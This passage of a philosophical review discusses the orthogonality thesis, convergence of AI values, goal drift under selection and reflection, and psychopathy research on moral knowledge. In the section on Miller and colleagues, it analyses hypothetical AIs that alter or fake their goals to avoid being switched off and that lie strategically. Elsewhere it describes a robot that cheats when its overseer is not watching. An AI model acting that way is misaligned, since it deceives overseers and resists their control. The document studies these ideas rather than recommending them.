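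A determined realist can still reply that understanding why suffering is bad is an intellectual achievement, that the professor hasn't fully managed it, and that anyone who did would care. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's arguments, predicts that a staunch realist would go further and hold that moral beliefs would overwhelm other motives. Dung's point about definitions does not refute this, but it shows that the realist needs evidence that such understanding exists and that skill at ordinary problems leads to it, which a definition of moral judgement cannot provide.

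According to Dung, a successful attack on the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some evidence that it doesn't. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, provided the reward doesn't come too rarely to learn from. Systems trained on video games often find a way to score without playing as intended, and such a system can become very competent at something completely pointless, such as moving in circles forever because that raises its score.

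The evidence is weaker for a superintelligence than for a game-playing system. Dung calls a system's reward its goal in a thin sense, in which describing a goal means describing a pattern in behaviour. He also leaves open whether engineers could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they chose. Perhaps only some rewards would work, which would limit the goals a very capable system could have. A system that learned entirely from labelled examples might not have goals at all, in which case his argument would not apply to it.

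### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in its premise about losing control, but instrumental intelligence in the orthogonality thesis. They try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

If both premises concern general intelligence, the superintelligence can do whatever humans can, and humans can question their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of his life. Müller and Cannon say that a defender of the argument must then claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, could reflect but would not, would reflect but never revise their goals, or would revise them but carry on as before. Humans are a counterexample to all four claims, since people sometimes revise their goals after reflection and act on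 the new ones.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be so dangerous. A chess program can beat any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so they find it hard to see how it would threaten humanity. They accept that such machines could do very significant damage if badly designed or badly used.

The chess program is a poor test of this because its skill is narrow. One definition Müller and Cannon quote describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A machine with that ability would have to understand off switches, bank accounts and people, and it could use this knowledge to win at chess. Häggström therefore argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Of the four options, he rejects the one where a superintelligence cannot reflect on its goals,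 since by definition it can do what humans can. He also rejects the one where it revises its goals and ignores the result, since its goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on its goals but rarely revise them.

Müller and Cannon also asked why their superintelligent Go player would never realise that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, then it is false, in that sense, that killing everyone is bad, and the machine's intelligence may be the reason it doesn't come to believe it.

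Häggström acknowledges that this reply assumes "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, which a realist denies. His "Moral Realism Tall Order" is the combined claim that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that they compel any such agent who knows them to act accordingly. If the Tall Order is true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was slightly circular, because it assumed that a stable final goal such as making paperclips is possible.

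Even if the Tall Order were true, humans would not be guaranteed to survive. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that the true morality might be a form of utilitarianism that values only pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would want to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and people would keep the Milky Way. But if the Tall Order were true, the superintelligence's makers could not count on it to accept the compromise, because it would do whatever morality required.

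Häggström also offers a picture, based on a suggestion from Armstrong, that makes the disagreement less stark. As an agent revises its goals, it moves through the space of all possible goals like a ball rolling over a landscape, and it may come to rest. Under the orthogonality thesis, the ground is flat nearly everywhere, so the ball stays roughly where the agent's designers put it. If the Tall Order is true, the whole landscape slopes down to one hollow, the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be several hollows, or the ball might never stop.

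If reflection could lead a machine to any of several stable sets of values, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis gives them, but their choices would still matter. They would need to find out which of those sets were good for people and give the machine starting values that led to one of them. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it means that evidence of a machine's goals drifting is not evidence that it is discovering moral truths. A machine that started with the goal of making paperclips might reflect for a year and settle on a goal that is just as bad.

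Häggström thinks we should assign the Tall Order some probability between zero and one. This lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence but doesn't eliminate it. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years near 10%.

### Does learning make agents better?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he is not fully on board with the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals releases self-replicating machines that destroy us all. He says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment", a remark that opens *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Aaronson finds it strange that a machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use any of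 it to question its instruction to make paperclips. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

Aaronson adds that the professors who supported Hitler were mostly mediocrities who resented better colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He concedes that Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were exceptions. A handful of careers from one country can't show much about intelligence in general, and people who already admire Planck are likely to remember the cases that fit his claim.

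Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still believe that education improves behaviour. A mother who wants her child to recover will look after him better once she learns which medicines work, although her goal hasn't changed. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, one reader argued that people often fail to cooperate because they are stupid as well as because they are bad, so knowledge can improve behaviour without improving motives. The reader was surprised that academics believed college makes students more ethical, and thought the idea worth testing. Even if college does have this effect, it may be only because most students already care about other people when they arrive.

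Bentham's Bulldog makes a more ambitious claim, starting from Parfit's man who does not care about future pain on Tuesdays. He argues that the man, if fully rational, would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a vastly more intelligent mind would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But the man has no false beliefs to correct, so the example suggests that an agent can know all the relevant facts and still want something absurd, which supports Bostrom more than his critics.

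The essay's better argument is that reasoning is general. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and would know that there can't be married bachelors. If it can discover such abstract truths by reasoning rather than observation, it can presumably discover moral ones too. We can imagine a machine that reasons well about everything except morality, but we can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, and nobody expects to find one.

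Moral mistakes, however, need not hinder an AI in the way mathematical mistakes do. A paperclip maximiser that gets its calculus wrong will build bridges that collapse and factories that waste steel. But it can have false beliefs about what is good and still make just as many paperclips, as long as it can predict what people will believe and do. So the pressures that make it good at calculus need not make it right about ethics. *Superintelligence 9* raises a related doubt by citing the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, whether or not they are true. Something similar might happen in a superintelligence.

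One reader of the essay replied that reasoning makes a person's beliefs more coherent, but that many different sets of beliefs are coherent, and clever philosophers settle on different ones depending on where they start. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths that their earlier beliefs did not contain. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over this same question. If reasoning only removes inconsistencies, a consistent paperclip maximiser has nothing to correct. If reasoning can also reveal that a consistent goal is worthless, we still need to know whether planning well is enough for an agent to discover this.

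Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, but still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

### What people expect of cleverer machines

Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people share this optimism in nine preregistered experiments on nearly 4,000 people in Britain. In the main experiments, participants read about either a man or an AI. In one, 695 participants read about an agent described as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Those who read about a highly intelligent agent rated it as more moral, whether it was the man or the AI. In another, 739 participants read about an agent whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman after a breakthrough. Ratings of its morality also rose, by about 0.9 points more for the AI than for the man on a seven-point scale.

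This might only mean that people expect a cleverer agent to know more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was wrong) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

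Among 362 people who received these instructions, the breakthrough raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points. It also raised ratings of moral motivation, by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Another 365 people estimated directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected greater intelligence to increase both traits, competence more than motivation, and this time there was no difference between Tom and OmegaAI.

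In this last experiment, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more trustworthy but also more dangerous. Across the nine experiments, being more intelligent sometimes made AI seem more dangerous, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent machine as more able to do harm but less inclined to.

Moral motivation ratings may have risen after the breakthrough partly because the agent started with very low intelligence. A machine like that may not understand what harm is, in which case it can hardly want to avoid it. Participants who gave a higher rating may have meant that the agent could now care, rather than that intelligence would make it care. The question about fairness also mentioned being "unbiased and impartial", which people might expect of any good computer. Neither point explains why participants thought a more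 intelligent OmegaAI would be more eager to help others, unless they assumed that its makers had built it to be helpful.

Myers and Everett point out that popular opinion can't settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They worry that people may be roughly right about current systems for the wrong reason. They write that more capable models do tend to match human moral judgements better, but largely because developers put a great deal of effort into safety training. Someone who credits the models' intelligence instead may see little need for that training. The descriptions of OmegaAI did not say how it was trained, so the experiments do not show whether knowing this would change people's minds.

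## Goals that change as an agent's understanding grows

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that an agent's values tend to change as its intelligence grows, but that different agents don't all arrive at the same values. She calls this the obliqueness thesis, because an oblique line is neither parallel to another line nor at a right angle to it. She rejects two other views. In one, an agent such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser can become more and more intelligent without changing its goal. In the other, a superintelligence discovers moral truths and ends up with the same goal wherever it started.

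### Neither fixed nor shared

Taylor uses the term "diagonality thesis" for the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence rises. She worded the thesis herself because she found no exact statement of it in the writings of Nick Land, the philosopher who inspired much of her thinking on the subject. Her main argument against it is that even a perfect reasoner has to start with some goals and beliefs. Expected utility theory doesn't specify a utility function or how probable an agent should initially consider claims that no evidence could ever test, so two perfect reasoners could disagree about both forever.

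At the other extreme, Taylor rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own. Real agents cannot calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, so they use shortcuts, and the less able ones often have inconsistent preferences. Parfit's man, for example, would lose money for nothing by paying to move his operation to Tuesday and paying again to move it back. A cleverer agent would notice this and fix its preferences, so more intelligent agents tend to be more consistent.

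A defender can reply that consistency doesn't dictate what an agent wants, since an agent can consistently want either paperclips or thumbtacks. But making an agent's preferences consistent can change what it wants. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has to give up one of these preferences to be consistent, and the preferences themselves don't determine which one.

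Taylor's model for this kind of change is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Many small programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, but the betting still moves them from their starting values towards consistency with the other probabilities. Taylor thinks, by analogy, that judgements about how good an outcome is may behave in the same way. A designer might try to keep the utility function out of the betting, but she says simple attempts to separate an agent's beliefs from its values have tended to fail because some process inside the system takes over and pursues its own goals.

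She also points out that people who have thought hard about ethics are more likely to accept conclusions that others find absurd. One such conclusion is that it is better to torture one person than to let an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. She offers no figures, though, and people who enjoy such puzzles may have been unusual to begin with.

Taylor's rough guess is that values are only "3 degrees" away from full convergence, but she admits she doesn't know exactly what the number measures. One reader replied that it still matters which kind of superintelligence people build, as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and we could accept only some of those values.

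### Valuing something that does not exist

Learning usually changes an agent's predictions without changing its goals. But sometimes an agent learns that the thing it values was part of a false theory. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) mention an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, and then works out that there is no heaven.

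If the agent is certain that heaven does not exist, every plan scores zero and it has no reason to prefer one to another. If it still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that heaven exists, it will act as a believer would. For example, if building churches would send five million more souls to an existing heaven, the churches are worth five expected souls, while any plan that doesn't affect how many souls reach heaven is worth nothing.

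The machine could instead look for the nearest thing to its goal in its new theory of the world. "Souls in heaven" might translate to "people living long and happy lives", which could lead it to build hospitals, or to "people dying contented", which could lead it to hand out sedatives. Its original goal doesn't determine which translation is correct. Researchers call this problem an ontological crisis, an ontology being a theory of what exists. Taylor has studied proposed methods of translation and finds none of them satisfactory. She concludes that intelligence affects an agent's goals by changing the concepts it uses to express them.

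Some changes of theory do less damage to an agent's goals. People still wanted water after learning that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, and a paperclip maximiser that learns quantum physics could presumably still recognise a paperclip. Taylor thinks the concept of a paperclip is most natural at roughly human intelligence and becomes more awkward above it, but an awkward concept may make the agent less efficient without changing its goal.

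The strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, also makes an exception for any difficulty that comes from the goal itself. A person paid to send souls to heaven would face the same difficulty as a machine with that goal, but the person could ask the customer what to do instead. A machine whose final goal is to get souls into heaven has no reason to act on what anyone else meant.

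### Why choices do not separate belief from value

Taylor also argues from the fact that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose two machines must each decide where to build a paperclip factory, and steel next year will be either cheap or expensive. A northern factory would make 100 boxes of paperclips if steel is cheap and 20 if it is expensive. A southern factory would make 40 boxes if steel is cheap and 60 if it is expensive.

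The first machine gives each state of the market a probability of 0.5 and scores every box at one point. The second thinks cheap steel has a probability of 0.8 and expensive steel 0.2. But it multiplies the score of each box by 0.625 if steel is cheap and by 2.5 if steel is expensive. Their calculations are:

| | Northern factory | Southern factory |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 |
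| Second machine | 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 | 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50 |

Both machines build in the north, and they would agree about any other pair of sites, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. If both revise their probabilities correctly, they will still rank the sites in the same order after new evidence about the steel market. An observer who sees only a machine's choices can't tell whether it assigns the two prices equal probability and values every box alike, or expects cheap steel but gives more weight to boxes made when steel is expensive.

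Taylor infers that because beliefs surely depend on intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and it does have a large gap. The example shows that an outside observer can't separate the machines' probabilities from their scores, but each machine might still store the two in separate files. Better reasoning could then change the probabilities without changing the scores.

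### Intelligence as its own goal

Land thinks values change in a particular direction, toward staying in operation, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent. Bostrom counts these as instrumental goals, but Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter, and that the most important is intelligence itself. He argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful means, and that an AI that concentrates on improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves some outside purpose. He doesn't expect such an AI to spare humanity, but he welcomes it anyway.

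In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee the murders. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also revise his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means putting one's present values above thinking, and that nobody can defend that choice by thinking.

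A paperclip maximiser could decide whether to take the pill by comparing the expected number of paperclips with and without it. Suppose it would make one million paperclips without the pill, ten million with it if its goal survived, and none if its goal changed. It should take the pill if the chance of its goal surviving is above 10%, so it might knowingly run a large risk of losing that goal. This supports Taylor's claim that growing intelligence can change values, but it gives no reason to think that the new goal would be intelligence.

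The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) tries to supply that reason. Its author accepts that intelligent machines need not be moral and that a paperclip maximiser could exist, but disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps reflecting on itself and improving will stay bound to some simple goal it happened to acquire in training. To keep a goal such as making paperclips, the machine would have to keep the concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changed, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals without these constraints. Agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options should therefore tend to win.

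The author's evidence comes mostly from humans. Evolution gave people drives that helped them survive and reproduce, but people later invented birth control, established monasteries and built the Large Hadron Collider. These examples suggest that intelligence changes what an agent pursues. They fit Taylor's view better than Land's, though, because monks, physicists and chess players have pursued different goals, and most of them want many things besides intelligence.

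The paperclip maximiser could also follow a simple strategy of studying physics and building computers while it has rivals, then making paperclips once they are gone. Until then it would behave much like an agent that values intelligence for its own sake, so competition would do little to favour one over the other. The author replies that motives must also survive reflection and changes in the agent's concepts, but doesn't estimate how much this would disadvantage a paperclip maximiser.

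Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose a maximiser falls 1% further behind its rival each year. After ten years it still has about 90% as many resources as its rival, but after a thousand it has less than 0.005%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether one agent can win early and prevent any further competition. The author considers this the central question, and argues that the winner would still need to repair itself, control its own copies and watch for new threats, and that intelligence would help with all of these tasks.

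An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares a goal that doesn't help its owner survive to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil upright for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself. How long such a goal lasts depends on how skilful its owner is, and a superintelligence that had defeated every rival might be very good at preserving it.

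One commenter on the April essay suggested that staying in control might not be very hard, since the world's largest organisations seem to control a growing share of its resources. The author replied that Rome and the British Empire also dominated their worlds and then decayed. But both had rivals beyond their borders, so their decline is poor evidence about a power without rivals.

Another commenter said that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and argued that if software agents can copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt each other's useful tricks, many simple agents that change quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply answers the point about ants better than the point about software,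 because software could change much faster than ants do.

Other readers complained that the essay attacked a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis. One said that even the strong form of the thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a world without competitors, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. Another participant had polled people on what the thesis implies, and 14 of the 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this misreading is, but some readers do mistake a claim about possible agents for a claim about likely ones.

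The selection argument is compatible with the possibility claim, because an agent can exist and then lose, as most species have. If the argument works, we can use it to predict which goals will be common after a long competition between agents that can change themselves. It is much less informative about the first powerful machine, because its makers choose its training and may have no serious competitor.

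### An AI that rewrites its own goal

Miller and colleagues describe another way competition could change a machine's goals, without mutation or mistake. A paperclip maximiser normally has reason to keep its goal, but other agents may treat it better if it changes that goal, so changing it may get the machine more paperclips.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and its programmers can see this and will switch it off with 90% probability. If it survives, it will make ten billion paperclips, so its expected output is one billion. If it gives half the weight in its utility function to the programmers' wishes, they will leave it running and it will make four billion. The change therefore serves its original goal. Promising to respect their wishes would not work, because the programmers know that the AI would break the promise once they were no longer a threat to it.

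Pretending to change its goals would get the machine even more paperclips, so the plan works only if other agents can observe at least part of its utility function. The machine must also care how they treat it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect little change in the goals of an AI that quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. They say the orthogonality thesis applies in full in that situation.

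The new values need not be kind. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 can frighten a partner into accepting $20, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent that can't bear to give in to blackmail is a poor target for it. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI is known to lie, it can leave them uncertain, and they may raid the fields instead of attacking the castle.

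A machine that changes its goal once may also end up worse off by its original standard. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that values thumbtacks and wants to get rid of paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips too. To prevent this, it should have added a rule at the first change that forbade any later change that was worse by its original standard. The thumbtack maximiser would also want its ally's new goal to be hard to change, since it would have little reason to trust the alliance if its ally could easily stop valuing thumbtacks.

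In the most extreme case, many AIs with the same technology compete for barely enough resources to survive. Each day they meet in pairs, and those that give more weight to being a good partner get more resources. If they can't agree to limit that weight, each has to give up nearly everything else it cares about, and they may all end up with almost the same utility function. They may instead settle into a stable mixture, for example of aggressive and passive agents. Here the values that influence other agents win, whereas Land expects the pursuit of intelligence to win. The environment determines which of these competition favours, so even if values converge under competition, we can't yet tell what they will converge on.

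Miller and colleagues present their examples as violations of the orthogonality thesis, but say the examples count only against a strong version of it. Their strong version, which differs from Yudkowsky's, holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Their weak version requires only that each such combination be possible in some environment. These combinations are possible where a powerful machine has nobody to bargain with, so the examples do not refute the weak version.

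### Values learned along with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen rejects paperclip scenarios as unrealistic and argues more directly against separating intelligence from values. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so evolution gave animals internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is both a prediction that the berry is harmful and a judgement that it is bad. Heylighen thinks knowledge and values evolved together in this way because an animal needs to notice what matters to its survival and ignore almost everything else.

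He argues that machines need values for the same reason. A chess player choosing among about 30 moves on each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. No computer could examine them all. This is a version of the frame problem in AI, and an agent can avoid it only if something directs its attention to the few possibilities worth considering.

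In a language model, that guidance comes from human text. The model learns which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen holds that plausibility includes moral acceptability, because most writers condemn murder and theft. A model given "Killing innocent people is" will very probably continue with "wrong". He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory has zero probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

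The argument gives a good reason to expect systems trained on human writing to tend to have some human values, but it doesn't show that the chance of an exception is zero. Which continuation is plausible depends on the text before it, and a model trained on crime novels can also predict what a murderer would say. It may have learned what people approve of without being motivated by it.

The frame problem is the part of the argument that could threaten the possibility claim, if no agent could manage its search without something like human values. But chess programs play better than any human, and they direct their search by estimating who is winning. A paperclip maximiser would similarly need a good sense of what matters for making paperclips, which is different from a sense of right and wrong. Heylighen adds that a machine could never list every obstacle to its plans, from termites to meteorites,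 let alone remove them all, but human manufacturers make a great many paperclips without doing so.

His conclusion about safety applies only to systems whose makers select them for usefulness. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour whichever copies spread fastest, and they could come to compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving them the ability to replicate. His warning depends on the assumption that an intelligent machine can have values that conflict with ours.

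## Moral sense and shared norms in people and machines

A person, like a language model, might know what others approve of without caring about it. Psychologists have looked for such people among psychopaths, whose typical traits include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In 1837 the physician James Prichard called the condition "moral insanity", and a century later the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed a missing moral sense among its main signs. Both descriptions leave open whether psychopaths are unable to tell right from wrong, or can tell them apart as well as anyone but are unmoved by the difference.

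### What psychopaths know

Early experiments suggested that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. The psychologist James Blair and others asked people about moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter for no reason, and about breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Adult psychopaths typically called both equally forbidden. Juvenile psychopaths made the opposite mistake and called most things permissible. This difference is odd if the same emotional defect explains both results. The researchers had also given the adults scenarios written for children.

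Offenders who want to make a good impression have a reason to condemn everything, so Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice version of the test, which leaves less room for strategic answers. They gave it to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

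Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. In a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which fits the usual picture of psychopaths as emotionally flat. All the men then answered 21 moral dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm. Neither their answers to the dilemmas nor their scores on a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing differed significantly.

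The paper's title claims more than the data can support. In eleven of the dilemmas, harming someone would help other people, and in four of those the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men. With only 14 psychopaths, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The men were also answering "Would you do it?", which is a question about choice rather than moral judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that French students' choices can differ from their moral judgments.

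Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas like the trolley cases. It was 0.10, which could easily be chance, for tests in which people rank reasons for an action and score higher for appeals to human rights than for self-interest.

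Even the figure for the dilemmas is poor evidence of ignorance, because Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers as the unusual ones, and many moral philosophers defend pushing the man off the footbridge to save five people. The average also combines widely varying results, with correlations in single samples ranging from −0.41 to 0.67. Fewer than a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Most of the others were students or members of the public who rated their own personalities in questionnaires, so the average is better evidence about slightly callous students than about violent criminals.

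Psychopathy is more clearly linked to what people say they care about. Marshall and colleagues pooled six studies of moral concerns and found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to preventing harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found the same pattern among 222 male offenders. Someone could easily give little weight to preventing harm and still know that other people object to cruelty.

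Some later work suggests that knowledge plays a part too. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits only distorted people's understanding of society's rules, they should have had the same effect on both questions. The results suggested that personal standards and knowledge of society's standards both matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can learn as a set of facts. It reports that psychopathy affects judgements about frightening people. Someone who has rarely felt afraid may not fully understand why threatening someone is wrong.

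Psychopaths therefore seem to know most, though perhaps not all, of what other people know about right and wrong. This gives externalists some support, but internalists can reply, as they do about the amoralist, that a psychopath is only reporting other people's opinions. None of these experiments measured whether a judgement motivated the person who made it.

The results count against the hope that moral knowledge reliably leads to good behaviour, and Cima's comparison group counts against it as much as the psychopaths do. The 23 offenders in that group had normal stress responses and gave ordinary answers to the dilemmas, but about a third had committed murder and nearly half had committed sexual offences.

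### Approval as a reward

If knowing the rules is not what makes most people keep them, an inborn drive may be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social behaviour, proposes one that he calls approval reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in scoring system. Pain lowers the score, food raises it when a person is hungry, and dozens of other things affect it. He thinks one of them is how other people feel about that person. When Ann talks to Zoe, Ann feels good if Zoe seems pleased with her and bad if Zoe seems annoyed with her.

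This drive could lead people to willingly follow norms that others first enforced on them. Suppose Ann jumps a queue and Zoe scowls at her. The scowl is unpleasant even if Zoe does nothing more. Ann's brain then generalises from real scowls to imagined ones, so the thought of jumping a queue feels bad even when nobody she knows is there, and waiting her turn makes her a little proud. She also starts to disapprove of people who push in and scowls at them, so they learn the norm in the same way.

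Byrnes argues that ordinary rewards don't have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, the robot would come to want her to notice it following the rules and would have no objection to cheating behind her back. A brain's scoring system, by contrast, can respond to the brain's own thoughts. A person can feel ashamed of a plan before acting on it, or ashamed of wanting to carry it out.

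According to Byrnes, approval reward is so constant in human life that people mistake its effects for features of intelligence in general. For example, most people would agree that if you are trying to help some creatures and they hate how you are doing it, you should try another way. This seems obvious to anyone who cares about the creatures' approval, but it would not be obvious to an agent that wanted only to bring about a certain result for them.

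Byrnes gives a similar explanation of how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now. He has never been a doctor, so past rewards for being one can't motivate him. Byrnes thinks the motive is nearly always immediate: the student feels proud of being on his way to a medical career, and tells his friends about it or imagines doing so. Someone saving for a car likewise enjoys being the kind of person who saves. People are so used to this that they distrust anyone who takes the first step of a long plan without visible social reward. When they hear that someone has taken a highly paid job to give the money away, they tend to assume he really wants the perks and status.

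Approval reward might also explain why people accept changes in their own values more calmly than a paperclip maximiser would. A person who takes her ideas about good character from people she admires has no particular reason to preserve her present values. If those people admire open-mindedness, she may be glad to find that her values have changed.

Nobody has confirmed that approval reward exists. Byrnes suggests it depends on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but says the details are unclear. Much of his case rests on everyday examples, which have other explanations. The student may like chemistry, and the saver may enjoy picturing the car. The hypothesis also counts an imagined audience as an audience, so it is hard to think of any patient act it couldn't explain, a problem Humeans also have with hidden desires.

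Psychopaths might provide a test, because Byrnes says some sociopaths arguably lack the drive for approval. Their nearly normal moral judgement fits this suggestion, since a person could learn the rules without caring what others think. Their narcissism fits it less well, because someone who craves admiration seems to have at least part of that drive.

Language models learn from the writing of people, who have this drive if it exists, and Byrnes accepts that the models show some of the behaviour it would produce. He says he doesn't know whether that behaviour would persist in much more capable models. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone would lack the drive unless its programmers put it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that. This is one reason he expects such agents to be ruthless.

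### Learning ethics without feelings

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that machines could learn from social life to respond to ethical concerns, as children do. This case for optimism, which Dung disputed, doesn't require machines to feel shame, pride or anything else.

Children seem to work out a good deal of ethics before adults teach them much of it. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task he has failed at, without encouragement or promise of reward. By three or four, they question an adult's order if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Railton explains this by how infants learn to make predictions. An infant depends on the people around her, so she has to learn what they want and believe. Her predictions improve when she stops assuming that everyone wants what she wants. By the time she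 can represent another person's goals and tell an accident from an attack, she has much of what she needs to judge right and wrong.

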